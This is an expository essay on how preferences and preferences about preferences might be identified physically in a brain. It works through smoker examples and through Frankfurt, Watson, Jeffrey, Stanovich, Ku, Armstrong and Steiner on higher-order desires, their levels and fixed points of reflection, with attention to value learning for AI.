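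The meaning of a thought is then what philosophers call an intension, a function that takes a possible world and returns whatever the thought refers to in that world. Ku shows why intensions are needed with "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which may refer to the same animals but differ in meaning because they could have referred to different ones. Since an intension does not depend on which world is actual, Ku can identify it from the brain alone. Intensions also give sensible results for thoughts about ghosts. "Whatever is making those footsteps in the attic" refers to a ghost in some worlds and a squirrel in others, and "the spirit that is making those footsteps" refers to nothing if there is only a squirrel.

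Every sensation has many causes, however. The smell of smoke comes from molecules in Paula's nose, the cigarette, the factory that made it and, eventually, the early universe. Combining several sensations helps, because the nearest common cause of the smell, the taste and the red glow is the lit cigarette. But "nearest" depends on which variables we include in the causal model. In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a commenter objected that a later stage of the theory, which combines several people's values, gives different results if we represent two outcomes as one. Ku answered that this first version takes the ontology of the world as given, perhaps from an oracle or an AI's own model.

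A commenter on the 2021 talk accepted Ku's test but asked for whom the explanation has to be better. Laplace's all-knowing intelligence would not predict Paula's behavior any better by attributing thoughts about cigarettes to her. The commenter would want to ask such a being to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire. Ku had said earlier in the discussion that physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role. That makes the observer irrelevant only if the definition of the role includes the rules for comparing explanations, such as how to measure their length. We have to choose those rules, but once we do, whether Paula's brain passes the test is a physical fact.

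### From brain states to cigarettes

A physical account can combine Ku's approach with de Blanc's. An implementation map would identify, in Paula's brain, the states of her own model and the utilities she attaches to them. A map like φ would then connect states of the physical world to states of her model, and composing her utility function with φ would rank physical states. Neither step requires us to know in advance what any brain state means. Both take as fixed the light, sound and chemicals that reach Paula and the movements she makes, all of which a physical model includes.

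By contrast, the terms "proposition", "latent variable" and "interpretation" presuppose that something in Paula's head is about something else. We can use the Jeffrey-Bolker formula or Kosoy's interpretation maps once we know what her states refer to, but neither gives us a way to find that out.

A drawback of the combined method is that if no map fits well, as with ghosts, there is no fact about which physical histories would satisfy the preference. We could still say that Paula is in a state that plays the role of wanting the ghosts to be happy, and predict what she will do because of it.

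The method works for cigarettes only if all the maps that fit about equally well agree on the cases that matter. Researchers could test this by training many different learning systems on the same records of smokers' lives and checking whether each develops a variable that matches "cigarette". If nearly all of them do, and their variables classify herbal cigarettes and heated tobacco the same way, then the pattern Paula's preference is about exists in the world whether or not anyone thinks of it, as Wentworth expects for trees. If the variables agree only about ordinary cigarettes, the physical world outside Paula doesn't determine what she wants in the unusual cases.

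Something inside Paula might still settle whether she wants cigarettes or nicotine. De Blanc notes that people go through ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they reinterpret their values. We could teach Paula that her craving is a response to nicotine and offer her a patch. If she loses interest in cigarettes, perhaps she wanted nicotine all along. But the lesson may also have changed what she wants. And Paula, like the woman who stops believing in ghosts, may not regard her first reaction as the right one.

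## Preferences about preferences

When Paula wonders whether her first reaction to the nicotine patch was the right one, she is judging her own preferences. A physical account has to identify whatever in her does the judging and explain what makes it a preference about preferences. Her behavior alone may not show this, because taking a pill to end a craving looks much like taking one to end a headache.

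### Three addicts

Frankfurt supplied most of the vocabulary for preferences about preferences in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A person's "will", in Frankfurt's sense, is the desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. Watson reprinted the paper alongside his own criticism of it in *Free Will* (1982).

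A second-order desire need not be a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to know what it is like to crave the drug. The doctor wants to crave the drug but does not want to take it, and he may make sure beforehand that he can't get any.

Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same irresistible physical craving.

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the desire to refrain to win, and he tries everything he can think of to make it win, but he always fails.
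- The wanton may have the same two conflicting desires and may be clever about getting the drug. But he has no second-order volitions, so he does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt counts all animals that have desires and all very young children as wantons.
- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would try to renew it.

All three take the drug every time, so a record of their drug-taking can't distinguish them. They differ in what else they do, and in what they would do if the craving weakened.

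Paula resembles the unwilling addict, except that she sometimes succeeds. Nora could resemble either the willing addict or the wanton, because her refusals of the pill fit both a woman who values her craving and one who has never thought about it. We might find out which she is by waiting until the craving faded and then offering her a way to bring it back. A willing addict would accept, while a wanton would have no particular reason to.

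### Ranking rankings

Jeffrey published *Preference among Preferences* in The Journal of Philosophy's *Preference and Probability* (1974), a double issue. His notation, which Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, discusses, uses a connective, "Pref", that joins two sentences. If S is "Paula smokes" and A is "Paula abstains", her first-order preference is

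S Pref A

This is itself a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "Pref":

(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)

In words, Paula would rather prefer abstaining than prefer smoking. If Nora is a willing smoker, her formula has the two brackets swapped. If she is a wanton, neither formula is true of her.

The notation suits a physical model because any construction that finds first-order preferences also picks out the histories in which Paula prefers smoking. "S Pref A" then corresponds to a set of histories, just as "it is raining in Lima" does, and a single ranking of histories can cover cigarettes, the weather and her own preferences. On this view, higher-order preferences are ordinary preferences that happen to be about preferences, including other people's. The economics paper *Preference over preferences* mentions parents who wish that their child preferred homework to television.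 It also treats the act of choosing as something people can value, so a man may care about willingly giving up one thing for another as well as about which thing he ends up with.

A later critic argued that Jeffrey's formula can't describe the unwilling addict, because a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. To see why one might think so, suppose that smoking tonight has a desirability of 0.5 for Paula, abstaining has a desirability of −2, and she does what she prefers nine times out of ten. Preferring to smoke then has a desirability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.25, and preferring to abstain has a desirability of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.75. So she should prefer to have the preference she already has, because it makes her likely to smoke, which is what she wants.

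Paula can escape this conclusion if her preference for smoking is bad in itself. If it comes with restlessness that lowers her utility by more than 2, she should want to be rid of it even though she wants to smoke. Frankfurt's doctor is the opposite case, because he values having a desire apart from the actions it leads to. If a preference matters only through the actions it leads to, "prefer" must mean different things inside and outside the brackets. For example, Paula may be disposed to smoke but judge that she would do better to abstain. Her wish not to prefer smoking is then a wish about her disposition, based on that judgement.

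### Only more desires

Frankfurt wanted second-order volitions to explain why the unwilling addict sides with one of his desires against the other. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objects that a second-order volition is just one more desire in the conflict, and that this doesn't explain why the addict should care whether it wins. He could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones, and a third-order desire would raise the same question.

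Frankfurt anticipated the problem in his original paper. He accepts that the series of orders has no theoretical limit, but says that a person can end it by committing himself decisively to a first-order desire. The commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work can say that no question arises about whether he wants to want to want this. Watson finds this arbitrary, unless the explanation rests on the commitment and not on the order of the desire. But people can commit themselves to a course of action without any second-order desire. Watson adds that Frankfurt took up this kind of problem again in *Identification and Externality*.

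A physical account can make some sense of decisiveness. Suppose we ask two smokers whether they are glad they want to quit. One says yes immediately, however we phrase the question, while the other shrugs or changes his answer from day to day. Their brains respond differently to the question, even if neither had considered it before. This difference makes decisiveness a matter of fact, but it gives the decisive smoker's wish no special authority. As Watson points out, the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them to like their lives, might also have second-order volitions that they successfully act on.

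If higher-order preferences are simply more preferences, the methods for finding first-order preferences apply to them too, so anyone who only wants to describe Paula can accept this objection. It matters more to someone who has to decide which of her preferences to serve. For example, Armstrong's plan to combine partial preferences from the top down gives the higher levels an authority that being higher does not by itself give them.

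Watson explains inner conflict by distinguishing valuing something from wanting it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket without seeing any value in doing so. Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that she would say make up a good and defensible life if she were calm and not deceiving herself. Her appetites, emotions and upbringing can move her to act against those values. He also thinks that people usually ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires should win. If Paula judges that she should abstain from smoking, she will want her desire to abstain to win for the same reasons, so her second-order volition is a by-product of her judgement about smoking.

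In physical terms, Watson's view requires two systems in the brain that can conflict, one that judges what is valuable and one that moves the person to act. He admits that behaviour alone will not easily distinguish them, because to value something is partly to be disposed to pursue it. "Cool" and "self-deceiving" would need physical definitions too. Still, his account predicts that Paula would stop minding her craving if researchers found that cigarettes were harmless, provided she objected to it only because it made her do something harmful. A woman who hated the craving itself would still mind it.

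Philosophers also disagree about whether second-order desires explain the common feeling that an addict's craving is not really their own. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) describes Sandra, who desperately wants heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that her true self is entirely on the side of the wish. Knobe then considers a reversed version of the case and concludes that second-order desires are not what matters in explaining this feeling.

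### Three signs of wanting to quit

Steiner begins with what an observer would notice, and gives three things we might mean by saying that a smoker wants to quit.

- She would take a pill that stopped her smoking if someone offered it.
- She has emotions and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit.
- If she were training a superhuman AI, she would try to edit its code so that it did not count smoking among her real preferences.

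He thinks these share a pattern but no essence. On this view, meta-preferences are a subset of preferences, which are patterns in people's behaviour and thoughts.

One sign can appear without the other. A smoker who distrusts pills may complain about her habit every morning yet refuse a pill for it. Another may talk about quitting only because her friends expect it, and leave the AI's code alone when nobody is watching. A commenter on *Stanovich on CEV*, a page of extracts from a book by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, asked how to distinguish a real second-order preference from the belief that it is good to think smoking is bad. Steiner's second sign is especially weak evidence for this distinction, since both smokers would say much the same things.

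Editing the code that describes her preferences seems the most direct sign that the smoker has a preference about them, but it isn't conclusive. The AI would act on that description, so she might edit it purely for the sake of her lungs, to stop the AI from bringing her cigarettes.

The case for a single wish is strongest when all three signs occur together. One statement about what the smoker wants may then predict her behaviour more concisely than three separate statements, as with the pill, the hypnosis and the route home. This is compatible with Steiner's denial of a shared essence, but whether a shared essence exists is partly a question for neuroscience. If the same brain state caused the pill-taking, the complaints and the editing in nearly all smokers, functionalists would have good reason to identify that state with the wish to quit.

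### What the agent has to know about itself

A third smoker, Rosa, takes the same pill as Paula because her doctor told her it lowers her blood pressure by reducing the activity of certain brain cells. Rosa doesn't know that these cells produce her craving. Suppose a smoker has the craving exactly when these cells are active. Then Rosa's wish for these cells to be quiet and a wish to be free of the craving would come true in the same histories. If we defined preferences only by the histories that satisfy them, we would have to call Rosa's wish a higher-order preference.

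Rosa's preference doesn't seem to be a preference about her preferences, because she doesn't think of the cells as having anything to do with what she wants. Paula does think of the pill that way. Some part of her brain represents her as a person with wants, and rates one version of that person above another. So to have a preference about its own preferences in the full sense, an agent must model itself, at least crudely.

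Armstrong's account includes this condition without a separate rule, because his preferences and meta-preferences differ only in what the labelled model is about. Paula's picture of a packet of cigarettes, labelled "good", is an ordinary partial preference, while her picture of herself without cravings, labelled "better", is a higher-order one. We need to know what her models refer to in order to tell which kind she has, so this account faces all the difficulties about the objects of preference.

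Ku represents higher-order preferences as separate higher-order utility functions in the mechanism and uses them to define the brain's rational utility function. This is the utility function the brain would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value or how to decide, and if nothing unrelated distorted its values. The brain's own higher-order utility functions determine which decisions are better.

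A distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the brain's higher-order criteria. Suppose Paula decides she would be better off without her craving for cigarettes and takes a pill that removes it. This change is not a distortion. But if someone slips the same pill into Nora's tea, the change in her values is a distortion, even though the chemistry is the same.

Ku first tried to extract the criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The later version simulates many ways a brain might continue and combines the results. A simulated brain could drift far from the original, so the ban on distortions is meant to keep the procedure from finding the values of what is effectively a different person.

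A commenter asked how to recognise a distortion, since what one person considers a bias another may consider a taste. The commenter thought that such distortions account for much of what makes people unique, and asked whether a higher-order criterion could also be a distortion. Ku answered that only the cause of a change matters, and that noise and bias were examples of what the definition would probably cover. A higher-order criterion is not a distortion merely because it is overridden by others. People who share a norm can also remain different if the norm depends on their present state.

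The answer is not circular, provided that we can find the higher-order utility functions before we classify any change as a distortion. But it does not address where those functions come from. Suppose that a tobacco advertisement makes a teenager proud of her craving. Her later decisions to keep the craving will satisfy her higher-order utilities. To count the advertisement as a distortion, Ku would have to go back to the utilities the teenager had before she saw it, and those came from her parents, her friends and earlier advertisements. A wanton has no higher-order utilities, so every change in its values would be a distortion.

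The proposals differ in what they require of the agent and in how well they distinguish the two smokers.

| What counts as higher-order | Must the agent model itself? | Does it separate Paula from Nora? |
|---|---|---|
| Worley's distribution over preferences | No | Not if we count only their evenings |
| Taking the pill | No | Yes, but a wish to please would look the same |
| Emotions and talk | For talk about one's own wants | Only if the two women feel or talk differently |
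| Editing a record of one's preferences | Yes | Only if we see what each would edit |
| Frankfurt's second-order volitions | Yes | Yes, if Paula has one and Nora lacks it or has the opposite one |
| Armstrong's labelled models | Yes, if only in part | Yes, if they label their own cravings differently |
| Ku's higher-order utility functions | It must represent different things it could value | Yes, if their functions differ |

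The proposals that require no self-model are the easiest to apply, but under them Rosa would qualify as having a higher-order preference as readily as Paula. The proposals that require a self-model can exclude Rosa, but applying them requires reading her thoughts.

### A series with no top

Jeffrey's notation allows a third level, and Stanovich describes how it might work in a smoker called John. John prefers smoking, and wishes that he preferred not to smoke. He may also care more about this wish than about his preference for smoking:

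[(A Pref S) Pref (S Pref A)] Pref (S Pref A)

Stanovich says that John's third-order judgement then ratifies his second-order one. This presumably adds to the pressure on him to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If his preference for smoking is stronger than his attachment to his wish to quit, he will probably do little about his habit and may eventually lose that wish. Stanovich also thinks that the struggle to make the levels of preference agree can unsettle first-order preferences. People may then be more easily swayed by the framing of their options, and violate the axioms of utility theory more often than bees do.

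We could test for the third level with a different pill that leaves the craving alone but removes the wish to be rid of it. Either this pill or the one that ends the craving would end the smoker's inner conflict. If Paula takes the pill that ends the craving but refuses the other, she probably wants to keep her wish to be rid of the craving. John might take the pill that removes this wish if he is only weakly attached to it.

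Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, gives another argument that leads to an endless series of levels. He holds that human values exist only as parts of a model of people and their surroundings, so we have to choose a model. To choose the one people think is best, we need to know their preferences about models. We can find those only by using another model of people, which we also have to choose.

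Steiner compares preferences about preferences with communication. Suppose a driver flashes her headlights at you because yours need checking. She expects you to work out why, and to know that she expects this. Steiner counts four layers of one person modelling another in this act. More layers are possible, but drivers do not need them, because each layer can leave out some of the detail in the layers it contains. He would like preferences to work the same way but fears they do not. The driver's model of you is a small part of her, and your model of her is a small part of that. With meta-preferences, each level seems to have to contain a whole person with preferences from the level below, so the levels get bigger.

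No brain can hold an endless series of levels, so we could describe only the few levels that people compute. This may be enough for a physical description of Paula, but an AI that followed this description would only imitate people, and Steiner wants a way to learn the values people would like to have. He considers two ways of dealing with the whole series.

### Higher levels as patches

Steiner prefers to treat the higher levels as patches, corrections to ordinary preferences that soon become negligible. Suppose Paula's utility for smoking exceeds her utility for abstaining by 1.39, as the logit rule implies. The corrections below are invented for illustration. Each is a quarter the size of the one before and has the opposite sign.

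| Levels included | Correction | Smoking minus abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| First | none | 1.39 |
| First and second | −2 | −0.61 |
| First to third | +0.5 | −0.11 |
| First to fourth | −0.125 | −0.24 |
| All | −1.6 in total | −0.21 |

The total is −2 / (1 + 1/4) = −1.6, so the corrections reverse Paula's preference. By the logit rule, a woman with the corrected utilities would smoke on about 45 evenings out of 100 instead of 80. We could have predicted the reversal after the first correction, since all the later ones together add back less than 0.5. If real corrections shrink like this, we can ignore the fifth level and above.

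If each correction is instead 1.5 times the size of the one before, the corrections are −2, +3, −4.5, +6.75 and so on, and the running totals are −0.61, 2.39, −2.11 and 4.64. Each new level changes the sign of the total and so reverses the verdict, and the totals never converge.

The theory does not guarantee that people's corrections shrink. It is also unclear how to measure them, since a wish to be free of a craving has no obvious size on the scale we derived from Paula's evenings. Setting its size at −2 is a normative assumption.

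Steiner's own sketch of a method doesn't use numbers. An AI that has learned to predict what people say might have one internal representation of "what humans want" and another of what they would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. The patch is the difference between the two. The AI would use a general idea of improvement, as most of us do when someone asks what a better person would do, rather than simulate anyone improving. The method needs no endless series, but the general idea may be a poor guide to Paula in particular. Steiner suspects that where people's views conflict strongly, they might cancel out, and he grants that we may want to simulate self-reflection more explicitly.

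### Preferences that choose themselves

The other treatment has each level generate the one below it, since one mind produces all the levels. If Paula's present preferences would lead her to choose slightly different ones, and those would lead her to choose others, we can look for preferences she would keep if she had them. Such preferences are a fixed point, the mathematical term for a value that a rule leaves unchanged.

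For illustration, let x be Paula's attitude to smoking, from −1 (entirely against) to 1 (entirely in favour), and suppose that each round of reflection replaces x with tanh(2x). This function follows an S-shaped curve that makes weak leanings stronger. An attitude survives reflection unchanged if

x = tanh(2x)

The equation has three solutions: 0, roughly 0.96 and roughly −0.96. If Paula starts at 0.1, her attitude goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and approaches 0.96. If she starts at −0.1, it approaches −0.96. A slight difference in her mood when she begins to reflect could therefore determine whether she becomes a committed smoker or a committed abstainer, and in either case she would approve of the result.

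Frankfurt's decisive commitments resemble fixed points, since a decisive person endorses the same desire at every order. Both a wholehearted smoker and a wholehearted abstainer meet this condition. Watson's complaint about arbitrariness applies here too, because we can't tell from self-endorsement alone whether Paula really wants to smoke or abstain.

Steiner suggests looking for a fixed point that stays close to real people. But if Paula starts with an attitude of 0.1, the closest fixed point is 0, and reflection moves her away from it. We have to decide whether to judge closeness by the distance between two sets of preferences or by where her reflection would take her.

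Steiner compares reflection to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for preferences that are still recognisably human and perhaps a little more consistent. Or it may run down the Mississippi to the ocean, which stands for many different agents ending up alike, with no trace of where each started. For example, if we replace tanh(2x) with tanh(x/2), the only fixed point is 0, and every smoker and abstainer drifts towards indifference.

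Steiner doubts that people change as smoothly as water flows. Reading a textbook might alter someone's higher-order preferences in a way that has little to do with the book's subject, and some choices change everything at once. In the tanh(2x) example, a sudden shift of −0.3 would move Paula from 0.1 to −0.2 and so to the opposite outcome. One possible remedy is to describe preferences by many abstract features, so that a jump in behaviour becomes a gradual change in the description. Image software can turn one face into another in this way, with a recognisable face at every step. A questioner suggested that an outcome only one jump away might count as close. Steiner more or less agreed that jumps need not undermine the model, but said the problem is how to measure the distance.

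### Preferences that depend on the facts

Many higher-order preferences are conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the example of someone who would want to accept a philosophical position if she heard a very convincing argument for it. People may also want to abandon a cause if putting it into practice leads to disaster. Some conditions have nothing to do with evidence. For example, a man might want to keep a belief however strong the evidence against it, but give it up if most of his friends did.

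The difference between conditional and unconditional preferences is partly a matter of wording. "I love chocolate" is unconditional, but the same person could instead say that she loves delicious things and finds chocolate delicious. *Conditional meta-preferences* goes further and describes every normative assumption as an attempt to specify how preferences depend on physical facts.

In a physical model, a conditional higher-order preference is a rule that takes what a person learns and returns the preferences she would then want to have. Most of the conditions never arise, so we can't learn most of the rule from her history. Suppose that Paula and another smoker both take the pill 9 times out of 10. If doctors announced that smoking was harmless, Paula would still want to lose her craving, while the other woman would want to keep hers. To detect this difference, we would have to give both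 women the news or find the rule in their brains, because we couldn't detect it by counting pills.

The order in which people learn things may also affect their preferences. If someone would adopt the first philosophical position she heard a good case for, her preferences depend on which philosopher she meets first. One participant in a discussion of this kind of inconsistency proposed showing the person that her view depends on such an accident and asking her for a further judgement. That works only if she has, or can form, a preference at the next level.

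### How many levels people have

Another participant in that discussion doubted that most people have more than about two levels of preferences. When someone's values conflict, such as concern about global warming and dislike of nuclear power, the person often seems to decide by feeling and social pressure rather than by a principle for resolving conflicts. The first participant said this did not match their experience. The doubter agreed that one can keep asking "why" for dozens of layers, but had meant explicit meta-preferences that explain the preferences below them.

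Stanovich considers three levels a realistic limit for most people, at least outside social matters. The two-pill test suggests why the limit might be low. We can easily say what Paula would do if she wanted to keep her wish to quit. A fourth-order preference would concern whether she wants to want to keep that wish, and it is hard to think of anything she would do differently depending on the answer.

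If we ask her a question at the fourth level anyway, she may well give an answer. Her answer wouldn't show that she already had a fourth-order preference, since people often form preferences when a choice requires them. Her brain might contain a self-model and a single process for judging whatever it represents, including the results of earlier judgements. She could then answer at any level she can understand, even though her brain stores preferences at only one or two.

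This would also explain why the highest level has no special standing. Stanovich observes that philosophers have tended to treat a person's highest-order desire as her true self. He prefers Otto Neurath's picture of sailors repairing their boat at sea, who stand on some planks while they replace others, and the planks they stand on may also be rotten. Paula can use her wish to quit to criticise her craving, and she can also use her enjoyment of smoking to ask whether the wish is worth the trouble.
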